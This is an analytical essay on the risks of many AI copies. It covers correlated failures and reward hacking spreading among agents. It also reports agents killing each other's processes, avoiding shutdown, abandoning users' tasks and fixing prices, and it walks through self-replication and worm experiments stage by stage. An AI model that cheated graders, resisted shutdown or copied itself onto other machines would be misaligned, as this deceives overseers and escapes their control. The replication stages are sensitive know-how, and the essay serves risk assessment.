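Which bank is worse off depends on how harm grows with the number acting together. If harm grows with the square of that number, expected harm is the average of its square. That is about 2 for the clerks (the variance plus the square of the mean, or about 1 + 1) and 10,000 for the copies (10,000² × 1/10,000).

| How harm grows | Expected harm, 10,000 clerks | Expected harm, 10,000 copies |
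|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number acting | 1 | 1 |
| With the square of the number acting together | About 2 | 10,000 |
| One bad actor does all the harm there is to do (1 unit) | 0.63 | 0.0001 |

Harm could plausibly grow with the square of the number of actors when it takes two of them to cause it. If one clerk has to enter a payment and another has to approve it, the number of dishonest pairs who could make a false payment grows roughly with the square of the number of dishonest clerks. Harm can also grow faster than the number of actors when a system absorbs small shocks but breaks under large ones. A bank can pay out a few worried depositors but not all of them on one morning, although a sudden threshold describes that case better than steady growth with the square.

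The rule is wrong for thefts from separate accounts, because those losses simply add up. It also fails in every case once the targets run out. If one bad actor is enough to cause the harm, as when anyone on the staff could leak a secret file, the clerks are by far the greater danger.

Real staffs and real copies both fall somewhere between the two banks. If ρ is the correlation between any two members of the workforce, expected harm under the squared rule is about 2 + 10,000ρ. A correlation of 0.01 gives about 102, some fifty times the figure for independent clerks. Human clerks can reach that level of correlation too. In 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo disclosed that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over unrequested accounts, which staff had opened under pressure to meet sales targets.

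Copies of an AI system can behave very similarly, even though each has its own task and history and most systems choose their words partly at random. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several examples. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Several agents with a free choice of subject titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents sharing a computer system of limited capacity all began submitting requests many times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

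Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Reach that users grant

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A system with that many users has wide reach without breaking into anything. Its access to most users' data and accounts is limited, but it grows as people connect the same models to their email, files and bank accounts.

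If each of those users had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million went badly wrong, the failures would affect 1,200 people a week. A company might never notice a scattered problem of that size. A single cause, such as a faulty update, could make the system fail for most users within hours.

An attacker can also exploit the copies' uniformity. The Anthropic system card warns that one malicious instruction in a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

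Economists and computer scientists study a milder version of the problem, called "algorithmic monoculture". In a 2021 paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all rank candidates with the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. A second employer using the same ranking repeats the first one's mistakes instead of assessing the candidates independently. Similar trading systems could likewise all sell at once.

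Buying models from several developers protects against shared errors less than one would expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A wrong answer in a test is very different from a harmful act, though, and nobody has measured how strongly serious misbehaviour is correlated across models.

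### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that start out independent can become correlated by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer.

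When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who did not read it cheated in 4 of 68. The failures were correlated because the same careless sentence led agents to cheat, even when they had no contact with each other.

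Rejecting a cheat only partly kept later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that an accepted cheat looks like permission, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the decision to accept it. The second is that the record gave agents a method, in the form of code that passed a test no honest solution could pass.

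To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after the same number of rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the result depends a good deal on the task.

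The results also depend heavily on the model. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may reflect its training, but Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments are good evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because Vaid planted the cheat and varied one thing at a time. They are weaker evidence about deployed systems. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, a single OpenAI model accounts for four-fifths of the agents, and the total counts each agent once for every round it played. Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation, where 70% of the agents shown an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated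 on the second, against 32% of those that started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that had only their predecessors' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though the researchers hadn't planted it. They told 100 agents working on mathematical problems not to cheat, but 14% did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and its false proofs went into a library that the other agents consulted for good technique. The agents then "solved" their last 34 problems in 27 minutes, the technology site tbreak reported. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

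In a similar incident, OpenAI agents learned ways to cheat from a shared message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it caused their misbehavior.

### Whether copies would cooperate

Karnofsky assumes that copies would work together but says little about how, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. There is now some direct evidence on how well copies work together, and much of it is unfavorable.

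Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes agents running Mythos 5 that were working on mathematical problems. A faulty harness started some of them in the same directory, so they had to share files and a limited allowance of computing services. Many of the agents shut down the others' processes and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic had observed this only once.

The company's researchers also set up such a conflict on purpose. They had three copies of one model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. With every model they tested, the copies soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. Some locked the others out of the machine. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict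 ended by force or never ended, but in 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes it ended in a truce.

A critic of the argument could point out that copies that sabotage each other do less harm to anyone else. The truces are less reassuring, because the copies settled their conflict among themselves at the expense of some users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the three agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the two losers abandoned the task their users had set them.

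Copies also work together badly in simpler ways. Anthropic split the facts needed for a decision among the four agents in each group, and the right choice depended on something only one of them knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In another test, swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, and every version was bad. Agents running older models made hundreds of conflicting changes, while those running most of the newer models avoided conflicts by barely editing each other's files.

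Groups of agents do better when the work divides easily. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, using a shared forum to coordinate, and they found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and searched a narrower part of the code. Within that part, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Agents also cooperate readily when it is profitable. In a simulated market, between three and eight agents began fixing prices almost at once when they had a private channel, and they matched each other's prices to the penny even without one.

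AI agents' current failures to cooperate may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train agents for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts, and companies have a commercial reason to do this. A planned attack by many copies would need that kind of teamwork, but correlated failures can happen without it. The agents that swamped the job queue, for example, were competing with each other.

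### Correcting every copy at once

Identical copies are also easier to oversee. A bank vetting 10,000 clerks has to investigate each one, but a test of one copy of an AI system is evidence about every copy, and testers can repeat it as often as they like. If a behaviour occurs on average once in 10,000 trials, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in about 30,000 trials, a modest number for software.

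A company can also apply a fix to every copy on its servers at once, whereas 10,000 clerks would each have to be trained and remember the training. Safeguards against hidden malicious instructions are one example. In a test of agents that use a web browser, such instructions succeeded against Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts with no additional safeguards, 6.5% with the first set of safeguards, and none with an updated set.

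This reply is strong where the developer controls the machines and knows what to test for. But thirty thousand trials provide no evidence about a situation that none of them includes. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and the Anthropic system card reports that Mythos 5 recognises tests at a significant rate.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release, and its other test results looked good. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later, which it could do quickly because it still had the previous version.

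## Copying itself from server to server

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because every copy of the model ran on servers it controlled. A company can't recall a copy running on a stranger's machine. The argument's second premise is that AI systems can copy themselves onto such machines. In May and June 2026, two research groups published experiments in which AI systems broke into machines and set up copies of themselves that broke into more. None of the targets in either group's experiments had active defences.

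### The stages of replication

A conventional worm is often a small file that runs as soon as it arrives. An AI system takes a good deal more moving, and the job has five stages:

1. Gain access to a suitable machine, by renting one, using a login or breaking in.
2. Move the weights there, or download them if they are public.
3. Start inference, which means installing the software that runs the model and getting the model to answer.
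4. Launch the copy, by installing the harness, connecting it to the model and giving it instructions.
5. Repeat the process from the new machine.

An attempt fails if any stage fails, so the success rates multiply. Suppose a system completes each of the first four stages 95% of the time, except for moving the weights, which it manages only 20% of the time. It will produce a working copy in 17% of attempts. If a newer model also moves the weights 95% of the time, that figure rises to 81%, although only one skill has improved.

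A lighter kind of copy skips the second and third stages. The new machine receives only the harness, which sends prompts to a model running elsewhere. This copy needs no GPU, so it can run on almost any computer, but it stops working when someone switches off the machine that runs the model.

### Tests before 2026

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system that could, by itself, make money, use it to buy computing power, install its own weights and harness on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy failed. The definition does not require the system to escape from its developer, since someone might leak or steal the weights.

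The team built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks it considered easier than real replication. The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts, and none completed any of the eight hardest tasks. All four could find a password in a file system, but none could install a small open-weight model on a rented server. The best attempt at the installation only rented the server and downloaded some relevant code. Another agent, asked to make sure its own harness would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the harness down if the real one had been on that machine.

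Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild. But they warned that the result might not hold for the next generation of models, or even for the same models with better harnesses.

The next tests mostly measured separate tasks. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their own models on parts of the job and found that the models could do only a few of the important parts. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues that covers obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting them up on new hardware and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten tries was enough. This standard is lenient, because a model with a 7% chance of success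 on each try has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the tries are independent. Nobody ran the tasks together as one job. Even so, the institute's measure of this ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process at once, but they supplied the access. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) covered two models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 open-weight models. A copy counted only if it had the same functions as the original, ran separately from it and answered a greeting.

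Each model received credentials for opening a container, a walled-off part of a server that behaves like a separate machine, and a short instruction to replicate itself into one. The researchers had left some necessary software off the installation list, so the model had to work out what was missing. It had 40 minutes or two hours, depending on its size.

Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two, with 32 billion and 123 billion weights, each succeeded seven times, and one with 14 billion, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Models with greater general ability succeeded more often (the correlation was 0.69), and none below a certain score on a general benchmark succeeded at all. The harness was general-purpose. It seems that models acquire this ability as they get better at using computers, which every developer is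 working on.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies found so little because their tests failed to bring out what the models could do. They may well be right, since harnesses have made a large difference in every later experiment. Still, "red line" is a strong phrase for what they measured. The models' achievement was working out the steps for themselves, since an ordinary installation script written for the machine could do the same work. The test left out finding a machine, getting onto it without its owner's agreement, getting past any defences and hiding afterwards.

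### Breaking in and copying the weights

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, added the break-in. They put an agent on one machine and a web application with one deliberate, easy flaw on another. The application contained login details for the machine it ran on. One prompt told the agent to break in, find those details and set up a full copy of a model and its harness on the target. The agent then worked without help. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a request. The team did more than 1,000 runs, using four common types of flaw.

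On the first target, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, succeeded in 33% of runs. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, also succeeded in 33% and needs only one GPU.

Each model had only 36 runs, but chance can't explain the improvement in Claude. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are probably too low for the best agents of late 2026.

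The older models failed in the later stages. The counts below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took control of target | Copied the weights | Started inference | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
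| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

Opus 4 took control of this easy target every time but usually failed to transfer 119 gigabytes of weights. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights but could rarely get the copied model to answer. Opus 4.6 did both. Like the early Claude models, GPT-5 had trouble after getting in. It logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy.

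The Qwen models failed more often at the break-in. The largest also failed often at the handover from the agent that had broken in to a second agent that was meant to do the copying. Air and colleagues attributed most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out and agents that filled their context windows, rather than to a lack of ability. They had not tuned their harness for the task, and a better one could probably prevent some of these failures.

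GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 77 of 124. The published success rates exclude refusals. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15% and Opus 4.6's from 81% to 72%. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of ability, especially for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. But the published rates overstate how often a customer who simply asked GPT-5.4 to do this would get a working copy.

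### Whose weights they were

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that models customers use over the internet have no access to their own weights. The researchers in this experiment therefore had Claude and GPT install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves, so a successful run by Opus 4.6 left a working Qwen on the target.

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. Claude installed a copy of Qwen, which would greatly limit how far such a system could spread. The new copy would attack the next machine with Qwen's abilities, and Qwen's success rate on the first target was 19%, compared with 81% for Claude. The copy would also lack Claude's training, so it would share Claude's aims only as far as written instructions could make it. The Claude result is an estimate of how well a strong agent could replicate itself if it had access to its own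 weights and a target big enough to run them.

Moving the weights may be easier for an open-weight model than the experiment suggests. In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out unprompted that Qwen was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and had the target download it from there.

### Chains of copies

To keep spreading, a copy must be able to attack another machine. The Palisade team saved the machines that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had captured and started new attacks from them. The copies succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, and each target had a different type of flaw. In a stricter version, where the agent itself had to launch the next attack, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16.

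One chain ran across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each break-in used a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working. They describe only one such chain and give no success rate. If each hop had the same 33% chance of success that this model had against the first target, all three would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

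Air and colleagues set the route in advance by giving each machine a setting that pointed to the next target, so no copy had to search for a victim. Every target had a suitable GPU, and none had a web application firewall, a limit on repeated requests or software to detect intruders. Real web applications also rarely hold login details for the server they run on. The researchers acknowledge all of this, and Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) also notes that real networks often have monitoring and blocking tools. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to "soft jelly".

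Futurism also quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warning that soon no one will be able to switch off rogue AI systems. An experiment on four prepared machines can't support that prediction. Palisade has published a simulator of what would happen if agents could hack and spread as effectively in the real world, but the experiment did not test whether they could. The improvement from 6% to 81% in nine months is much better evidence for his worry.

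According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts doubted that such copying could go unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Palisade answers that the machines worth capturing have GPUs, and their owners move large models around all the time. Both points seem fair, but the experiment didn't test whether the copying would be noticed, because nobody was trying to catch the agents.

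Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an expert who spoke to Live Science, described the system as "a worm with a planner attached". That description makes it sound less like a machine coming to life, but earlier worms had no planner. Palisade's targets were easy, so they required little planning.

### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested the planner on a more varied set of targets. They built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices such as a camera. They gave every machine at least one weakness. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, including 11 from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and others were human mistakes, such as a default password.

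The worm started on one machine and had no information about the rest of the network. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. Earlier evaluations had rated models of that size too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues attribute their better results to the harness, which split the job into phases, kept notes on what the agent had found, made it drop approaches that kept failing and supplied reference material that a small model has not memorised.

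The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 machines. On average it correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 (70% of the network) and launched copies of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for five generations in a typical run and seven at most. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) reported that the worm had exploited nearly three-quarters of the network, and the paper gives 73.8%. That figure appears to be the share the worm took over of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified.

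Only 44% of individual attempts to break in succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a sensible approach but made a mistake in carrying it out. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 69% after two attempts and 82% after three. In practice, some machines were harder to break into than others, and the spread slowed once most of those left were the harder ones.

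A worm can retry failed break-ins at little risk when nobody is watching. At a success rate of 44%, it would have failed about 29 times while making 23 break-ins. If defenders had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each failure, they would have noticed at least one failure in 95% of runs. The worm would then not have had seven undisturbed days, though defenders might still have reacted too slowly.

The network had no antivirus software, firewall or other active defences. Every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Every machine was also vulnerable, whereas a worm on a real network would have to find the weak machines among many sound ones. The worm never had to find targets on the open internet. The team deliberately omitted features for hiding it, so its activity left regular traces that monitoring software could be designed to recognise. They warn that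 a criminal would not omit those features.

The researchers expected that they could not trust any safeguard within the agent's reach, so they put the controls that confined it outside the virtual machines. This caution was justified, because on several occasions the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt.

### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The harness supplied published information about these flaws, and the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. A model can therefore use a flaw it didn't learn about in training.

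The worm depended on other people to find and explain the flaws. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says that the prototype, unlike Anthropic's Mythos, does not discover unknown weaknesses. Known flaws are still dangerous because owners are often slow to install fixes. According to Guan and colleagues, attackers were exploiting one of these three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure.

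### Copies with and without a model

The main Toronto runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model. The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 networks running at once, so they ran the model on a shared pool outside the networks. Each copy sent its requests back through the copies before it to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. The 20.4 copies were therefore the lighter kind, with a harness on the new machine and the model elsewhere.

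The worm is designed so that copies on machines with GPUs can take over from one another, which is why Guan and colleagues write that it has no single point of failure. In the main runs, however, unplugging the first machine would have cut off every copy from its model.

A separate test covered the missing stages. The researchers attached real GPUs to the five machines that were supposed to have them and gave the agent administrator logins. The agent then had to start a model on the machine and launch a copy of itself that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It launched the lighter kind of copy in 30 of the same 32 attempts (93.8%). Most of the gap came from difficulty installing and running the model.

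The agent also had more help with copying than Palisade's did. It kept making errors when it tried to install itself unaided, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the agent, installed what it needed and started it. The model only had to handle any problems that came up. With those tools, it launched a copy on 88% of the machines it had captured. That figure reflects the researchers' engineering as much as the model's ability, though a criminal could write such tools too.

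The three teams thus left different parts of the work to the AI system:

| Stage | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues, main runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Researchers named it | Researchers named it | Agent searched a small network |
| Gain access | Researchers supplied credentials | Agent used one easy flaw | Agent used many kinds of weakness |
| Move the weights | Agent | Agent | Not tested |
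| Start inference | Agent | Agent | Tested separately |
| Launch the copy | Agent | Agent | Agent, with purpose-built tools |
| Repeat | Not tested | Up to three hops | Up to seven generations |

An attacker would have to combine the break-ins in the right-hand column with the copying in the middle column. Nothing in the results suggests that the two are incompatible, but because both stages must succeed, the overall success rate would be lower than the rate either experiment reports for its own stage.

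### Why one patch is not enough

WannaCry could spread by itself only to machines with one particular flaw, so patching that flaw blocked its spread. Even a worm with several exploits, all chosen before its release, stops spreading once defenders have fixed every flaw it can use.

The Toronto worm adapts to each machine. Its model examines what is running there, guesses at a weakness, tries to exploit it, and changes the plan if that fails. The researchers had put the flaw that WannaCry exploited on only one of their 33 machines, so patching it would have protected that machine and left the worm 32 others to try.

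An invented example shows how little a single patch achieves. Suppose a worm can use any of 20 weaknesses, and each is present on 10% of machines, independently of the others. The share of machines with at least one is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If defenders remove one weakness everywhere, the share falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. They would have to remove 19 of the 20 weaknesses to bring it down to 10%. If a fixed worm uses only one of these weaknesses, patching that weakness everywhere cuts the share from 10% to zero.

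Some weaknesses, such as weak passwords and careless set-ups, have no patch. These are human errors, as the University of Toronto points out, and somebody has to find and correct them on each machine. The worm broke into machines with weaknesses of this general kind in 55% of attempts, and into those with published software flaws in 52%, when every machine counts equally.

Experts disagree about how alarming this is. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026), David Lie, a computer security researcher who had commented on the team's manuscript, called the worm a "wake-up call". *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) quotes others who saw no cause for panic. That title is true of any single patch, but it would be a bad guide to policy because the prototype used only known kinds of weakness. A company that installed all its updates, set strong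 passwords and divided up its network would have left the worm very few weaknesses to exploit.

A sceptic could also say that the two kinds of worm differ only in degree, since a programmer could give a conventional worm hundreds of published exploits to try. Guan and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that making such a worm choose well and recover from failure would take a lot of engineering. They add that careless set-ups differ from one machine to the next, so a ready-made exploit often won't work. That seems right for set-up errors, but for published flaws the AI mostly saves the attacker work.

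However, an adaptive worm that can use a different ordinary exploit on each machine may not need the elite exploit that lone hackers lack. The estimates by Halstead and Righetti leave out such worms and may therefore be too low.

An adaptive worm spreads more slowly than a conventional one because it has to query its model hundreds of times for each target. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, while WannaCry averaged about nine machines a second for seven hours. The Toronto worm did not speed up much as it made more copies, perhaps because they all shared a limited pool of GPUs. Guan and colleagues expect adaptive worms to become faster as models and hardware improve.

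## Spreading through household devices and other people's AI agents

The AI worms in the Palisade and Toronto experiments depended on GPUs, which few machines have. An AI system could also spread without capturing any powerful machine, by pooling the processors of many cheap household devices or by sending instructions to AI agents that other people already run and pay for.

### Botnets

A botnet is a network of infected devices controlled by whoever infected them. The devices' owners seldom notice, because an infected camera or television box usually keeps working. Operators use botnets to flood websites with traffic until the sites stop responding, or rent them to criminals who want their traffic to look like it comes from ordinary homes.

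The best-studied botnet is Mirai, which three young Americans built in 2016. Their worm searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers and tried a short list of factory-set passwords on them. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed its growth in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling every 75 minutes at first. It then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices and later peaked at about 600,000. In October 2016 an attacker used Mirai to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many Americans could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for much of a day.

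Automatic security updates have made personal computers much harder for a lone hacker's worm to infect, but cheap household devices often get no updates.

More recent botnets have relied on off-brand television boxes that run Android. In June 2025 the FBI warned that one of them, BADBOX 2.0, consisted of millions of devices, and that criminals had infected some of them before anyone bought them. Google sued the operators a month later and put the number at more than 10 million. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that another botnet, Kimwolf, had over 2 million devices at its peak, most of them television boxes and cheap routers. These counts are rough because researchers often count internet addresses, and one device may use several addresses in a month, while several devices in a home may share one.

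### Anthropic's device study

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman have tested whether an AI worm could run on hardware like this. Their October 2026 paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reports several experiments, each on a different part of what such a worm would have to do.

In one experiment, an agent running a model with 9 billion weights had to start inference on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. According to 量子位, the machines included a Mac, a gaming graphics card and a small Nvidia circuit board, and the agent installed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights rather than its own model.

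The small model did better when it could read notes from earlier attempts. Its success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Letting it ask a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice didn't help, because the small model didn't ask useful questions.

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each. They wanted to run a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, but each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model. They therefore split the model by layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and put two on each box. To produce a token, each box ran its layers and passed the result to the next box over a local network. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. People had set all this up, so the experiment showed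 only that the hardware could run such a model.

The last experiment tested whether an AI worm could spread between devices. The researchers rented eight cloud machines, isolated them from the internet and ran software on them that imitated Android devices. They put the worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and start a model on each. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but never completed the whole cycle.

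The test made breaking in very easy because every imitation device had an open debug port, a developer connection that accepted commands without a login. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The set-up was somewhat realistic, since some cheap boxes leave the factory with such a port open, but a worm on the internet would also encounter many devices that it couldn't enter this way.

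A more serious limitation is that GLM-5.2 was never on the devices. It was too large for them, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. The devices received the 8-billion-weight Llama, which is much less capable. Unplugging the server would have stopped the spread. The Palisade experiment had the same limitation, because Claude installed a copy of Qwen rather than itself.

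Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small models may be able to copy their own weights from device to device soon after. They call the date a rough estimate. The forecast is plausible, since a 27-billion-weight Qwen has already copied itself between servers in Palisade's tests. But a small model as skilled as GLM-5.2 would still have to run on the television boxes, at a tiny fraction of a server's speed.

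### What an agent could do at 0.39 tokens a second

The daily output of the 15 boxes is easy to calculate:

0.39 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 33,700 tokens a day

That is about 25,000 English words, from hardware that cost $825. A copy writing 50 tokens a second on a proper server would produce 128 times as much. A person could instead spend the $825 on renting the single GPU that Palisade's smaller models needed, which would last at least 17 days. Television boxes are poor value as computing power, but a worm's author wouldn't be paying for them.

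At this speed, a 200-token email takes about eight and a half minutes to write, so one set of boxes could write nearly 170 a day. The model could also keep notes, choose among ready-made tools and slowly work through a problem that doesn't change in the meantime. If breaking into an unfamiliar device took 300 steps of 200 tokens each, the model would need a little under two days to write the 60,000 tokens, plus reading time. Once it had found a way in, an ordinary program could repeat the break-in on identical devices without using the model.

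The agent could not do anything that requires quick reactions, such as holding a phone conversation or outpacing a defender who was changing passwords. If a bank sent a login code that expired after 30 seconds, the agent could write only about 12 tokens in that time. A program of 10,000 tokens would take seven hours to write, and the first draft might not work.

One box is even more limited. Saxton tried small models on a household computer that also had 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with one billion weights wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read, but this was the model that tried to switch on a light that didn't exist. The next size up, with 4 billion weights, needed about 3.6 gigabytes when only 3 were free. A worm on such devices therefore has to use either a quick model that makes elementary mistakes or a better one that runs very slowly across many boxes.

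Splitting a model across many boxes also makes it fragile, because it stops working if any one of them is off. If each box is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on together only 46% of the time. Storing each piece on two boxes would make the model available 96% of the time, but each copy would then need 30 boxes.

量子位 reports the researchers' calculation for a botnet the size of Kimwolf. Two million devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies. The article gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, roughly that of 40 high-end GPUs. At the measured 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be only 52,000, so the larger figure must be based on faster devices or better software.

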